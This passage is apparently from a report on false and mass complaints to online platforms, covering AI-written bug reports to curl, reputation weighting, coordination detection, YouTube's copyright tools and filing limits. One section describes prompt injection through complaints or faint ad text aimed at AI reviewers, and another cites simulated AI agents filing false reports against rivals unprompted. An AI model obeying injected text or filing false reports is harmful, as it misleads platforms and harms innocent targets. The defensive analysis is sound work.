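Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that by July 2025 about 20% of that year's reports to curl were "AI slop", meaning long, confident descriptions of flaws that did not exist, and that only about 5% of all reports had turned out to be genuine. He described the defences he tried in a talk covered by LWN, a news site for Linux developers. When he added a question about AI use to the form, people answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Banned users could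 return the next day with a new account. Public shaming helped a little. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

By April the slop had almost vanished, although nearly every report now involved AI. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg says that curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15–16% of them were genuine vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI. The people reading the reports had more work even though the reports were better. For every 100 reports that arrived in 2025, about 200 were now arriving. The number of genuine vulnerabilities rose from 5 to about 30, and the rest rose from 95 to about 170, though more of the rest now identified some lesser bug.

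Stenberg's account does not show how much of the change came from better AI tools and how much from ending the payments. In the model, ending the bounty lowered V for people who reported invented flaws in the hope of being paid, while skilled researchers had other reasons to report real ones. Cutting off the money behind false complaints might have a similar effect, but that money comes from clients and victims, whom platforms do not control.

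A bigger difference is that curl's developers can check a report by reading the code and trying to reproduce the flaw, so a tool that finds more real flaws leads to better reports. A platform cannot rerun the events behind a defamation claim. An AI tool that writes better claims still cannot determine whether the Ghent shop really sells stolen goods, and either side can use it.

### Help for people with a real complaint

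Honest people often write poor complaints. When the DSA reached smaller platforms in February 2024, Tumblr opened a form for reporting illegal content. By the end of June it had received 362 notices, of which only four were precise, properly substantiated and about content that Tumblr's own rules allowed. According to the *Transparency Report Update* for that period from Automattic, which owns Tumblr, 206 came from outside the EU or did not report a broken law. Automattic blamed its confusing forms and added a menu of reasons to Tumblr's form.

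According to Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2025), 76% of the 105 items reported to Tumblr as illegal in early 2025 broke some rule, up from 56% in the previous half-year. People still chose the wrong category. None of the 16 reports of terrorist content led to a removal for terrorism, but Tumblr suspended 75% of the reported items for other reasons, usually violence.

An AI assistant could help them more than the menu did. It could point out that the exact link is missing, suggest the right category, or turn an angry paragraph into a dated list of events. Someone reporting a former partner in a second language, or someone too upset to tell the story in order, stands to gain the most. But the assistant may add a law that does not apply or make the events sound worse than they were, and the sender may sign the complaint without noticing.

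The assistant would help a liar just as readily. In the first section's invented example, 400 of 1,000 reports were wrong, and acting only on reports that looked strong led to 50 wrongful removals and 150 missed harms. If everyone used AI and every report looked strong, the same rule would miss no harms but cause 400 wrongful removals. The text box that Shim and Jhaver tested on flagging forms would still give complainants a voice, but a well-written answer would be weaker evidence that the complaint is true.

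### What AI reviewers can and cannot check

Platforms can also use AI to read complaints, and for some claims it is a good defence. Software can open the link to see whether anything is there, which would have caught most of Enforcity's notices without generative AI. It can compare the supposed original with the supposed copy, which could have exposed the claim against Press Gazette's first story immediately. It can also group duplicates, so that a person reads one complaint instead of fifty.

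These checks work because they compare the claim with information from outside the complaint. Cloudflare uses automation mainly for streaming and phishing (imitating a trusted website to steal passwords) and relies on people for other kinds of abuse in stored files. Those cases took a median of 5.7 days, including time for the customer to respond. A victim of threats would like a faster answer, but a language model given only the complaint and the post has no way to check who took a photograph or whether the person in it agreed to its publication.

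Automatic decisions also encourage repeated attempts. If each false notice had an independent 0.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 differently worded notices at ten cents each would spend about $10 for a 55% chance that at least one worked. Real attempts are not independent, and a platform can reduce the risk by treating all complaints about one item as a single case, so that rewording a complaint does not lead to a new decision. Hiding the reasons for a refusal would also help, but honest complainants need those reasons to correct their mistakes.

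### Why AI-written text is a poor test of truth

Curl's experience is a strong argument against rejecting complaints because they sound as if AI wrote them. A filter for AI wording would have removed a lot of slop in 2025, but by April 2026 it would have blocked nearly every genuine report. Even before reports improved, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

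The same holds even if false complainants use AI more often than honest ones. Suppose that 80% of the 400 wrong reports and 60% of the 600 right ones involve AI, and that a detector never makes a mistake. It would flag 320 wrong reports and 360 right ones. Rejecting them all would turn away more honest complainants than dishonest ones, and people who needed help with the writing would be affected most. Real detectors also make mistakes, and a determined liar can rewrite the text or type the lie by hand.

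Repeated wording is better evidence, but AI weakens it in two ways. A sender who asks AI to rephrase each notice would not leave the kind of trail that Tax Policy Associates followed. Honest complainants who don't know each other may also start to sound alike. Stenberg notices that curl now easily gets very detailed duplicate reports from people using AI tools. If many victims of one scam asked the same chatbot for help, their complaints could look like an organised campaign.

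### Complaints written to steer an AI reviewer

A language model receives its instructions and the material it has to judge as one body of text, and it can mistake one for the other. A complaint could include a sentence telling the model to treat the matter as urgent or already verified. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An invented court ruling may work without looking like a command, if the model accepts it as fact and cannot look it up.

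Uploaders can try the same technique to keep harmful content up, rather than to get legitimate content removed. A scam advertiser might add text to an ad, perhaps too faint for people to notice, telling the reviewing software that the advertiser has passed all checks.

Telling the model to ignore such instructions helps but doesn't always work. A safer design limits what the complaint can change. The platform can have the model summarise the complaint and pick out the link, the alleged violation and the evidence offered. Separate software then checks those items, and a person decides any case that rests on the sender's word. The platform can also run the same case twice, once with the sender's story and once with only the link and the category. If the decision changes, the model relied on the story, and a person should review the complaint before the platform removes anything. These reviews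 take up staff time that the platform wanted to save.

Successful manipulation does less damage where the uploader can appeal, as in the EU, because a person should then see the complaint. The Take It Down Act gives uploaders no appeal, so a planted sentence could keep a performer's pictures offline indefinitely.

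## Counting and weighing reports from many people

When the text of a complaint proves little, a platform can check who sent it, how often that person's past reports were right, and whether other people reached the same view independently. These checks are the main defence against mass reporting. They stop crowds of careless or disposable accounts fairly well, but a patient attacker can get around them, and they tend to push first-time reporters, including many victims, to the back of the queue.

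### Bare thresholds

Some services act once enough reports arrive. *Mass flagging abuse*, a post on the forum of the games company Blizzard, explains that the forum hides a post when its flags pass a threshold and then sends it to the moderators. A player can have several game characters, and the forum treats each as a separate account, so one person can supply several of the flags needed to hide a post.

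Blizzard deals with flag abuse after the post has been hidden. Its moderators can see who flagged the post, the reasons they gave and their flag histories, including whether several characters belong to one player. They suspend abusers for longer each time, and eventually permanently. A player who suspects harassment through flags can send the moderators a link and ask them to investigate. The flag histories are the useful part of this system, but only when a moderator has time to read them, and the post stays hidden until then.

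A high threshold protects targets from small groups of false reporters, but it can also fail real victims. If the threshold is 20 reports, a teenager whose tormentor posts to 15 classmates gets no help, because too few people see the post to reach it. Thresholds do less damage when the consequence is mild. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025) notes that on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, several reports against an account trigger a "humanity check". A user who is falsely reported there loses a little time but keeps the account.

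### How much one report should count

A better system gives each report a weight that depends on the sender's record. Suppose Ines has filed ten reports, and reviewers found that eight were right and two were wrong. For someone with *a* right reports and *b* wrong ones, a standard estimate of accuracy is

(a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

This amounts to starting everyone with one imaginary right report and one imaginary wrong one, so a single lucky report does not make anyone look perfectly reliable. For Ines it gives 9/12, or 0.75.

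Now assume she judges good and bad posts equally well. She reports 75% of the bad posts she considers and 25% of the good ones, so she is three times as likely to report a post if it is bad. Her report multiplies the odds of a violation by three. (Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't.) In general the factor is accuracy / (1 − accuracy), which simplifies to (a + 1) / (b + 1).

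| Right reports | Wrong reports | Estimated accuracy | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 98 | 2 | 0.97 | 33 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 1 |

Suppose 2% of posts of a certain kind break a rule, so the odds that one does are 2 to 98, or about 0.02. One report from Ines multiplies those odds by 3, which raises the chance of a violation to about 6%. If ten people with her record each look at the post and report it independently, the odds are multiplied by 3 ten times, or by 59,049 in total, and the chance of a violation is over 99.9%.

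It is safer for a platform to ignore reports from people with bad records than to apply the formula to them. Someone with two correct reports and eight wrong ones has a factor of 1/3, so their report would count in the post's favour. A scammer could then protect an advertisement by reporting it from accounts with bad records.

The formula also overlooks the difference between how often a person's reports were right, which a platform usually knows, and how well the person tells good posts from bad ones. If only 2% of the posts Ines sees break a rule and three-quarters of her reports are right, she is very discerning, and one report from her should raise the chance that a post breaks a rule from 2% to 75%. A factor of 3 is much more cautious. Some caution makes sense, because the platform can't be sure that she found the post herself.

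### Why ten reports can be worth one

The 99.9% figure holds only if the ten reports are separate judgments. If one member of a group chat shares a link and the other nine report it without looking, the platform has ten reports but only one person's judgment. Counted as one report, they raise the chance to only about 6%. This is true even if nobody in the group is lying. The man who told Zhang and colleagues that he might flag a post on a trusted friend's word would add no information beyond the friend's own judgment.

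| Independent judgments behind ten reports | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 99.9% |

The platform's estimate of how many separate judgments the reports represent can therefore matter more than any one reporter's record. A few organisers can get a post removed if the estimate is too high, and ten people who each lost money to the same scam count as one if it is too low.

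### Detecting organised reporters

Researchers have mostly studied coordination in public posts, because platforms keep reports private, but the same methods apply to reports. *Setting the clock* (2026) describes how software connects accounts that share an action, such as posting the same link, gives each connection a strength, and looks for groups whose members are more tightly connected than chance would explain. Two accounts can end up in the same group without ever having interacted. For mass reporting, the obvious shared action is reporting the same target.

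Reports that arrive a minute apart are more suspicious than reports a month apart. A long time window for linking reports picks up coincidences, while a short one misses a campaign that spreads its reports over several days. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) compares several methods, including one that connects accounts that repost the same things within seven days and another that looks for similar wording in posts that are close together in time. The comparison left out users with fewer than ten shared activities, which excluded some who really were coordinated. A similar cutoff for reports would miss a mass reporter who uses each account three times.

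Platforms can also use information that outsiders lack, such as whether the reporters all arrived through one link, created their accounts in the same week or used the same device. Perhaps the best sign of coordination is a history of reporting the same targets. Strangers may all report one viral video, but they are unlikely to also report the same six obscure accounts.

Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, first look for unusual activity without considering who took part. They applied their method to old Amazon reviews, to which they had added invented manipulators. For each product and period, the software measured how far the spread of star ratings had moved from its usual pattern and subtracted the movement expected by chance. It then added the result to the score of every account that had posted a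 review in that period. Accounts that repeatedly posted in distorted periods built up high scores. Busy but honest accounts mostly did not, because their ordinary periods offset the distorted ones.

When the manipulators hardly reused their accounts, the score was no better than chance at telling them from ordinary reviewers. With more reuse, it had about an 80% chance of ranking a random manipulator above a random ordinary account. In a test with both kinds of manipulation, combining the method with a search for accounts that often act together raised this chance from 75% to 87%. Applied to reports, the method could detect when a page that usually draws a few spam flags suddenly draws hundreds for impersonation, then check which of the reporters had taken part in other spikes.

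Guo and colleagues exclude one-off attacks and disposable accounts because neither builds up a reporting history. A mass reporter with a supply of fresh accounts could use each one only once. Filing limits are meant to make fresh accounts harder to use.

### Honest crowds that look organised

People often do the same thing at the same time without planning it, as *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out. If a footballer misses a penalty and receives racist abuse, thousands of supporters may report the same comments within minutes. Many will have followed the same link from a fan page, and some will have opened an account just to report them. These reports are true, even though they show nearly every sign of an organised attack.

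*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) treats coordination, inauthenticity and harm as separate. Activists may coordinate openly under their own names, while a person acting alone may use a fake account. According to the paper, researchers have become good at detecting coordination but have had only limited success in telling authentic groups from inauthentic ones, or harmless groups from harmful ones.

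An earlier test shows the same weakness. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) trained software to distinguish Twitter disinformation campaigns from legitimate communities. On later activity by campaigns included in its training, the software scored 0.98 on a measure that combines missed campaigns and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. On unfamiliar activity, the score fell to 0.71, mainly because of more false alarms.

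When most bursts of reports are honest, even a good detector of false reports can flag more honest bursts than false ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform gets 1,000 sudden bursts of reports in a month, 50 of them organised and false. A detector that catches 90% of the false bursts and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones will flag 45 false bursts and 95 honest ones. A platform that discarded every flagged burst would throw out about two honest bursts for each false one.

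This is a strong reason to discount organised reports instead of rejecting them. If a platform counts a group's reports as one, the complaint still enters the queue, where a reviewer can examine the post. That was all the TikTok users needed when they organised against the man abusing a murdered girl's mother. A platform also has to check what a group says. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) finds that misleading claims clustered in a small subset of coordinated groups, and that neither toxic nor fearful language reliably identified them. For reports, the equivalent would be to check a sample of the group's earlier complaints.

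### Learning who is reliable

By 2017 Facebook had launched a tool in Germany that let users report fake news. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) presents Detective, an algorithm for handling such reports. In each period, Detective uses the flags to choose a few stories for an expert to check. It blocks a story only if the expert judges it fake, and it uses each verdict to update its estimate of how accurately each person who saw the story flags fake news.

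Detective improves on the simple formula by tracking both how often each person flags fake stories and how often they leave genuine ones alone. A single figure would hide the difference between people who flag almost everything and people who flag almost nothing. The algorithm also counts people who saw a story and did not flag it. Twenty flags from 40 viewers are stronger evidence that a story is fake than twenty from 100,000, but each viewer who doesn't flag should count for very little because most viewers never check a story.

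The researchers tested Detective in a simulation based on a real network of 4,039 Facebook users. Users posted 25 new stories in each period, about a fifth of them fake, and the expert could check five. Some users were right 90% of the time, hostile users were right 10% of the time, and the rest guessed. Detective did nearly as well as a version that knew everyone's accuracy in advance. An algorithm that assumed everyone was 60% accurate did worse as the share of hostile users grew, while Detective remained effective even when they were the majority.

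This result probably overstates how well the method works. The hostile users were wrong nine times out of ten, so an algorithm that recognises them can treat their flags as evidence of the opposite. But a real attacker can report honestly on everything except one target. The simulation also included an expert who was always right, and no such expert exists for the Ghent shop owner's complaint.

### When the crowd grades itself

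Without an expert, a platform might judge each person by how often they agree with the eventual outcome. X does something similar in Community Notes, where volunteers add context to misleading posts and other volunteers rate the notes. The system publishes notes that people with differing views find helpful, and it drops raters whose ratings match the outcome less than two-thirds of the time. Rating down a good note is much like filing a false report, since both aim to keep something from being seen.

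In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters. The code's filter removed most bad raters when there were few of them. But once about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, they changed the outcomes the filter used to assess them, so it stopped removing them and no helpful notes were published. Raters who attacked only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of all raters to suppress all of that side's notes. When honest raters were biased or polarised, as little as 5% could suppress nearly all of those notes. Notes on the other side were unaffected.

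The same problem arises if a platform counts a report as correct whenever the post is removed. Each successful false report then gives the attacker's next one more weight. When an appeal succeeds, the platform should therefore also correct the reporter's record.

Scoring people by agreement can also change how honest people behave. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened after X tied contributors' privileges to agreement with the outcome in September 2022. The share of raters on the minority side of the main political divide fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 users active before and after the change, the correlation between how well a note fitted a rater's views and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. A comparison over time cannot prove that the rule caused these changes, but people who fear losing their privileges have a reason to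 vote with the majority. On a reporting system, members of a minority might stop reporting abuse that most reviewers fail to recognise.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose ratings are predictable once the system allows for their views, whether or not they agree with the majority. On ratings from 2023 and 2024, this reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28% and the average error by 6%. But someone who always files false reports against the same enemy is also predictable, so this method needs an outside check on whether the reports are true.

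### Attackers who build a good record first

An attacker can earn a high weight by reporting obvious spam, which is easy to find and which reviewers nearly always remove. An account with 98 right reports and 2 wrong ones has a factor of 33. If two such accounts falsely report a post with a 2% starting chance of a violation, and the platform treats the accounts as unconnected, the formula raises that chance to about 96%. The two accounts have nearly the same effect as ten ordinary ones. A platform can cap the factor, or keep separate records for each kind of claim so that correct spam reports don't add weight to an account's impersonation reports.

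Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested several ways to penalise mixed records. They ran simulations in which AI agents competed at marketing, chatbot services or fishing, and could report one another for breaking the rules. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, agents built on models trained on bad advice and insecure code filed false reports against rivals without being told to. In the fishing simulation, their reports were mostly accurate, perhaps because a rival's overfishing hurt them too.

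In the basic version of their system, every agent starts with a reputation of two-thirds, which rises or falls with its record. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to the target's total, and a small AI model checks the target once the total is high enough. An agent that mixes true and false reports can keep some influence forever. To prevent this, the researchers made a false report count more against an agent than a true one counted for it, and then made each further false report count more than the last. The table applies their formulas to three invented records, with false reports counting three times as much in the last two columns.

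| Record | Equal weight | False reports count triple | Triple, and rising each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 right, 10 wrong | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 95 right, 5 wrong | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 950 right, 50 wrong | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.20 |

Rising penalties came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of attacker. A harsher rule, which expelled anyone whose report failed the check, did best in several combinations with blatant liars. But it did worse than chance in one, because it also expelled honest agents who made mistakes.

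This rule has a serious drawback. In the bottom row of the table, a volunteer who is right 95% of the time and files 1,000 reports ends up with a reputation of 0.20, far below a newcomer's. Any honest person who keeps making occasional mistakes will eventually lose influence. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, too few for the problem to become severe.

Discourse, the software behind many online forums, avoids this by ignoring old mistakes. According to Discourse's *Managing user reputation and flag priorities*, a flag's weight depends partly on the sender's last 100 flags. If the rising penalty in the table used the same limit, the volunteer would stay at around 0.68. Discourse also gives more weight to members with a higher "trust level". In an earlier version, accuracy could only add to a member's weight, so a trusted member with a poor record kept a strong vote. Being wrong more than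 30% of the time now reduces a member's weight. One forum user complained that it had become impossible to tell members how many flags would hide a post. The same uncertainty makes it harder for attackers to know how many accounts they need.

### The first-time reporter

Under the simple formula, a person with no record has a factor of 1, so their report doesn't change the estimated chance of a violation. If ten victims of a new scam report it and none has reported anything before, the estimate stays at 2%, however independent their reports are. Many victims have no record, because people rarely need a reporting form until something happens to them.

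The formula gives a factor of 1 both to someone with no record and to someone with a record of being unreliable, such as 100 right reports and 100 wrong ones. *User Flagging Ratio report scores*, a discussion of a Discourse tool for spotting bad flaggers, describes the same flaw in that tool, which gives both people a score of zero. A reviewer should consider the newcomer's report but can fairly ignore the unreliable person's.

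Newcomers may be at a disadvantage even when a person reads the report. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) compared pairs of similar security reports submitted to bug-bounty programmes. In 155 pairs (about 60%), the reporter with the higher reputation got the better result. This does not prove that reviewers favoured experienced reporters, who may explain themselves better.

One remedy is to base newcomers' starting weight on how often reviewers have upheld first reports in the past. If reviewers uphold two-thirds of them, a newcomer's factor could be 2, and reports from ten independent newcomers would raise the chance from 2% to about 95%. This also makes new accounts more useful to attackers, so the platform depends more on detecting accounts that are linked.

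A platform can also set aside some reviews for reports from people it knows little about. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that an algorithm which always trusts its current best guess about each user can keep making mistakes forever. In their example, one user is known to be slightly better than chance, and another is either always right or always wrong. An algorithm that keeps following the first user never learns whether the second is reliable. Their Detective algorithm avoids this by sometimes acting on an unconfirmed guess, which uses a few expert checks but may reveal a very reliable reporter.

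The sender's record should hardly matter when a reviewer can confirm the problem from the post itself, as with a death threat. Weighting reports by the sender's record is most useful for minor or doubtful claims, where a delay usually does less harm.

### Using reports only to order the queue

A platform can also use reports to decide which posts reviewers see first, but not what happens to those posts. YouTube's *How Flagging Works* (2006) said that flags alone never removed a video. YouTube still says that trained reviewers check flagged videos before it acts, except for spam and copies of material it has already judged. Instagram says that the number of reports doesn't determine whether it removes something.

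User reports are only one factor in a post's place in the review queue. Meta says it considers how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Its reviewers used to spend most of their time on content that users had reported, much of it minor or clearly harmless. A user's report can create a job in Meta's system, which ranks jobs by predicted views, predicted severity and the time a review will take, according to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024). LinkedIn also uses reports to rank its queue, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). Social Media Today reports that LinkedIn's reordering cut the average time to catch violating posts by about 60%.

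Under this arrangement, a false report wastes a reviewer's time but cannot hide anything by itself. However, ranking by views disadvantages people whose abusers have small audiences. A post humiliating one pupil in front of 15 classmates will rank below a mildly misleading video with a million views unless severity is weighted heavily. If there are too few reviewers to reach the bottom of the queue, the reports there are in effect rejected.

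Reports can also reduce a post's reach without removing it. TechSpot reports that LinkedIn members used a new "Seems like AI slop" option more than a million times after its launch on 30 July 2026. LinkedIn combines these reports with its own detection software, and says that views of what it classes as slop have fallen by 40%. Rivals could falsely flag a human author's posts, which might then lose readers. LinkedIn is introducing a notice that tells authors when members have flagged their posts this way.

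Reporter records can stop the attack through strikes, which ordering the queue does not do by itself. In the earlier invented example, false reports about 100 of one person's posts had about a one in three chance of closing the account. If the platform treats the attackers as a single reporter and stops sending their reports to reviewers after ten, the chance of three strikes falls below one in a thousand. But if it doesn't connect the attackers' accounts, each one starts with a clean record and the attack works as before.

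## Limits on who may file and how often

Platforms can make new accounts less useful to mass reporters by limiting who can file reports and how often. They can require an account, cap the number of reports, charge for them, or reserve the most powerful tools for people they have vetted. The best evidence on such limits comes from YouTube, which runs four copyright tools and publishes how often it catches abuse in three of them.

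### YouTube's four copyright tools

Anyone with a YouTube account can request a video's removal through the copyright webform. The Copyright Match Tool finds possible copies of a person's videos. It is open to anyone who has submitted a valid webform request and to members of the Partner Program, through which creators earn money from their videos. Content ID claims matching videos automatically, and applicants have to show that they need it, understand copyright and have the staff to run it. The Enterprise Webform is for experienced claimants who send many requests, and is open to Content ID partners and a small number of other copyright owners and anti-piracy firms.

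The table combines YouTube's figures for July to December 2023 on who used each tool and how many of the requests its reviewers judged abusive.

| Tool | Users with access | Active users | Requests or claims | Detected abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webform | Billions | 169,424 | 1.5 million | 6.17% |
| Copyright Match Tool | 3.1 million | 98,503 | 2.2 million | 0.96% |
| Enterprise Webform | 8,511 | 2,064 | 3.4 million | 0.00% |
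| Content ID | 7,791 | 4,511 | 1.02 billion | No comparable figure |

YouTube counts a request as abusive if its reviewers reject it as a deliberate and probably false claim of ownership. The common abusers it lists are impersonators, reputation managers, competitors and people who backdate copies. YouTube counts honest mistakes separately, as invalid requests. These made up 6.48% of requests through the webform, 4.04% through the Match Tool and 1.34% through the Enterprise Webform.

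An applicant for one of YouTube's stronger tools mainly needs a history of complete and valid takedown requests. Someone YouTube turns down can apply again after 90 days and should use their existing tools in the meantime. The requirement suits a company whose films people copy every week. A musician who finds one stolen recording every few years will never build such a history, although she can pay a service provider to use Content ID on her behalf.

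### What the abuse rates show

The gap between the tools persisted in 2025. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* (2026), YouTube again judged more than 6% of webform requests abusive, more than ten times the rate for all its other removal tools combined. This multiple depends heavily on the Enterprise Webform, which handles the most requests and has almost no detected abuse. In late 2023, the webform's rate was about six times that of the Match Tool alone.

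The gap was wider in the first half of 2021, when YouTube judged over 8% of webform requests abusive, against 0.2% or less in the restricted tools. That October it opened the Match Tool to anyone who had submitted a valid webform request. The highest abuse rate among the restricted tools then rose to 0.3% in early 2022, 0.5% in late 2022 and 0.96% in late 2023, while the number of channels with access grew from over 2 million to 3.1 million.

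This could be because the old restriction had been keeping abusers out, but YouTube may also have become better at catching them. The new entry test is weak too, because a false webform notice that fools the reviewers counts as a valid request and can qualify its sender for the stronger tool.

The comparison between tools is weaker evidence of the limits' effect than it seems, because vetted users already differ from the public. A film studio would probably send few false claims through the public webform either. If YouTube gave everybody the Enterprise Webform, abusers would file their false claims there. To measure the effect of the limits, YouTube would have to give a stronger tool to a random selection of webform users and compare them with the rest.

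The figures also include only the abuse that YouTube catches. YouTube accepted the claims against Monitori's videos, and the statistics count such claims as ordinary removals. The 0.00% for the Enterprise Webform could be partly because reviewers look less closely at senders they trust. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* (2021) says that a YouTube spokesperson could not comment when the site asked whether YouTube treated Enterprise Webform notices differently.

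A low error rate can still mean many errors when each user sends a lot of requests. The average active user of the Enterprise Webform sent about 1,640 requests in the half-year, of which 22 were invalid. The average webform user sent nine, of which about one was invalid or abusive.

With Content ID, one mistake can affect thousands of videos. YouTube describes a news channel that uploaded a reference file containing NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover. The software then claimed other channels' videos that used the footage, including NASA's own. Uploaders successfully disputed about 2.8 million Content ID claims from late 2023, roughly 30 times the number of abusive requests that YouTube caught in the webform. Many of those claims will have been honest mistakes, and some disputes succeeded only because the claimant did not answer in time. Most Content ID claims divert a video's advertising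 income rather than block the video. But a platform that looked only at its abuse rates would miss most of the wrong claims.

Vetting sometimes lets in fraudsters. TorrentFreak reports that in 2021 US prosecutors indicted two men accused of taking millions of dollars in advertising revenue by falsely claiming, through Content ID, to represent copyright owners. People whom YouTube has never vetted can also get in through an intermediary, as when somebody used a music distributor's access to claim Murphy Campbell's videos.

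YouTube therefore keeps checking after it grants access. When its team finds a doubtful reference file, it asks the partner to cut out the problem section, withdraw the file or request another review. If the partner does not respond, YouTube removes the file and releases every claim based on it. It also reviews whether partners still need Content ID. The number of partners with access fell from over 9,000 in 2022 to 7,626 in 2025, but YouTube doesn't say how many partners it removed or whether any lost access for making bad claims.

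### Mandatory accounts

The mildest limit is to accept reports only from people with an account, as YouTube does with its webform. The platform can then link each report to the account's history and suspend people who abuse the form. The requirement hinders attackers less than it hinders victims who have left the platform or never joined it, because attackers can buy or create accounts in bulk.

*Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (Hakami, Shafin and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 230 students at an American university about abuse they had suffered online. Of the 19 most severely affected, 11 had stopped using the platform where the abuse happened, compared with 8 of the 81 who reported little or no effect. The numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, compulsory accounts would shut out some of the people with the most serious complaints.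 One student had closed her Instagram account because her abuser could so easily open new ones and impersonate people. If reporting required an account, she would have to rejoin Instagram to report another impersonation.

An open form can still ask for some contact details. The DSA generally requires a name and email address with a notice, and a platform can email the sender a confirmation link and wait for a click before reviewing the notice. Confirming takes most honest people a few seconds and stops the crudest scripts, but it does little against someone with many email addresses.

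### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many reports one sender can file in a given time. It works best against a single person with a script, like the members of Kayser-Bril's Telegram group who could report the same Instagram user hundreds of times. Allowing one report per account on each post removes most of the script's advantage and barely affects honest users, who rarely need to report the same post twice.

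A cap on the total number of reports has a greater drawback. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform allows each account ten reports a month. In the earlier example, 100 false reports gave an attacker a one in three chance of closing an account. The attacker would now need ten accounts to file those reports instead of one. But the cap would also prevent a woman who receives 300 abusive messages in one night from reporting more than ten of them.

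Counting only rejected reports is fairer but doesn't solve the problem. If the platform blocks people after ten rejections, a mass reporter whose reports are rejected 98% of the time can file about ten. The woman with 300 messages to report can file about 50 if reviewers accept four out of five, which leaves 250 unreported.

Merging the extra reports is better than refusing them. After a user's tenth report, the platform can add anything else they report about the same person or incident to a single case, which one reviewer reads as a whole. The attacker no longer gets a new chance of a reviewer's mistake with each report, and the woman can still submit all 300 messages. The reviewer may also understand the messages better together, since one that looks harmless alone can be plainly threatening as the 200th in a row.

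For legal notices, a platform can limit how many each sender has waiting for review. If Automattic had capped this at 50, Enforcity could not have filled the queue with hundreds of useless notices. A platform would need to raise the limit for a helpline that reports on behalf of many victims. The platform would also need legal advice, because refusing to receive a valid copyright notice could endanger its safe harbour.

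According to YouTube's *Use the Enterprise Copyright Match Tool*, a user can select at most 100 videos for one bulk request. This slows down large mistakes, but YouTube doesn't limit the total, so the user can send another batch immediately.

### Fees and deposits

A fee makes each false complaint cost money, even if software writes it for free. Hakami and colleagues propose a system called ARI, in which platforms charge people who report abuse and hold the money in escrow, where neither side can use it until the case ends. If the complaint proves right, the reporter gets the money back and the platform can charge the abuser a penalty. If it proves wrong, the reporter loses the money. The platform could exempt some people, such as minors with a clean reporting record.

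The effect follows from the earlier model of when a false complaint pays. If D is the deposit, and the sender loses it whenever the complaint fails, a false complaint pays without any other punishment when

p × V > c + (1 − p) × D

which is the same as

p > (c + D) / (V + D)

As before, p is the chance of success, V is the value of the removal, and c is the cost of filing. If c is ten cents, the sender breaks even at the following values of p.

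| Deposit | p needed if V = $3,000 | p needed if V = $50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| $5 | 0.17% | 9% |
| $20 | 0.67% | 29% |

A $20 deposit restores nearly all of the barrier that existed when a notice cost $20 to write by hand. It is a strong defence against someone to whom a removal is worth $50, but a much weaker one against a takedown seller who charges thousands. Deposits would also make the attack through strikes more expensive. If the deposit were $5 and reviewers rejected 98 of 100 false reports, the attacker would lose $490.

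Honest people would lose money too, because reviewers often reject true complaints. In the Michigan experiment, X acted on none of the 25 requests sent through its form for non-consensual nudity. Real victims would have lost their deposits. Some people have no bank card, and others share an account with the person they are reporting, who would see the payment. To exempt minors, the platform would have to find out which complainants are minors.

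Other parts of ARI could create new reasons to lie. Hakami and colleagues suggest that platforms give victims who report abuse a share of the penalties. This raises V, since anyone whose false complaint succeeds would earn money directly from the target. The curl project found that paying for security reports attracted people who invented flaws, and ending the payments may have helped drive them away.

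Under ARI, other users would also decide whether each reported post is abusive, by a majority or weighted vote. One of the students Hakami and colleagues interviewed pointed out that Nepali people may find something offensive that Indian people do not. A Nepali complainant could therefore lose a deposit because most of the voters did not recognise the insult. ARI is untested, and its other proposals, such as keeping deleted posts for six months as evidence, do not depend on the deposit.

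### Verified bulk senders and audits

Strict conditions suit bulk senders better than individuals, because bulk senders are few, file for a living, and can handle some paperwork. The largest also send far more requests than any platform could check. According to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*, Google Search processed over five billion copyright removal requests in 2025, about 14 million a day. Most of the increase in requests came from one sender, Link-Busters, and many of the links were to pages Google had never indexed.

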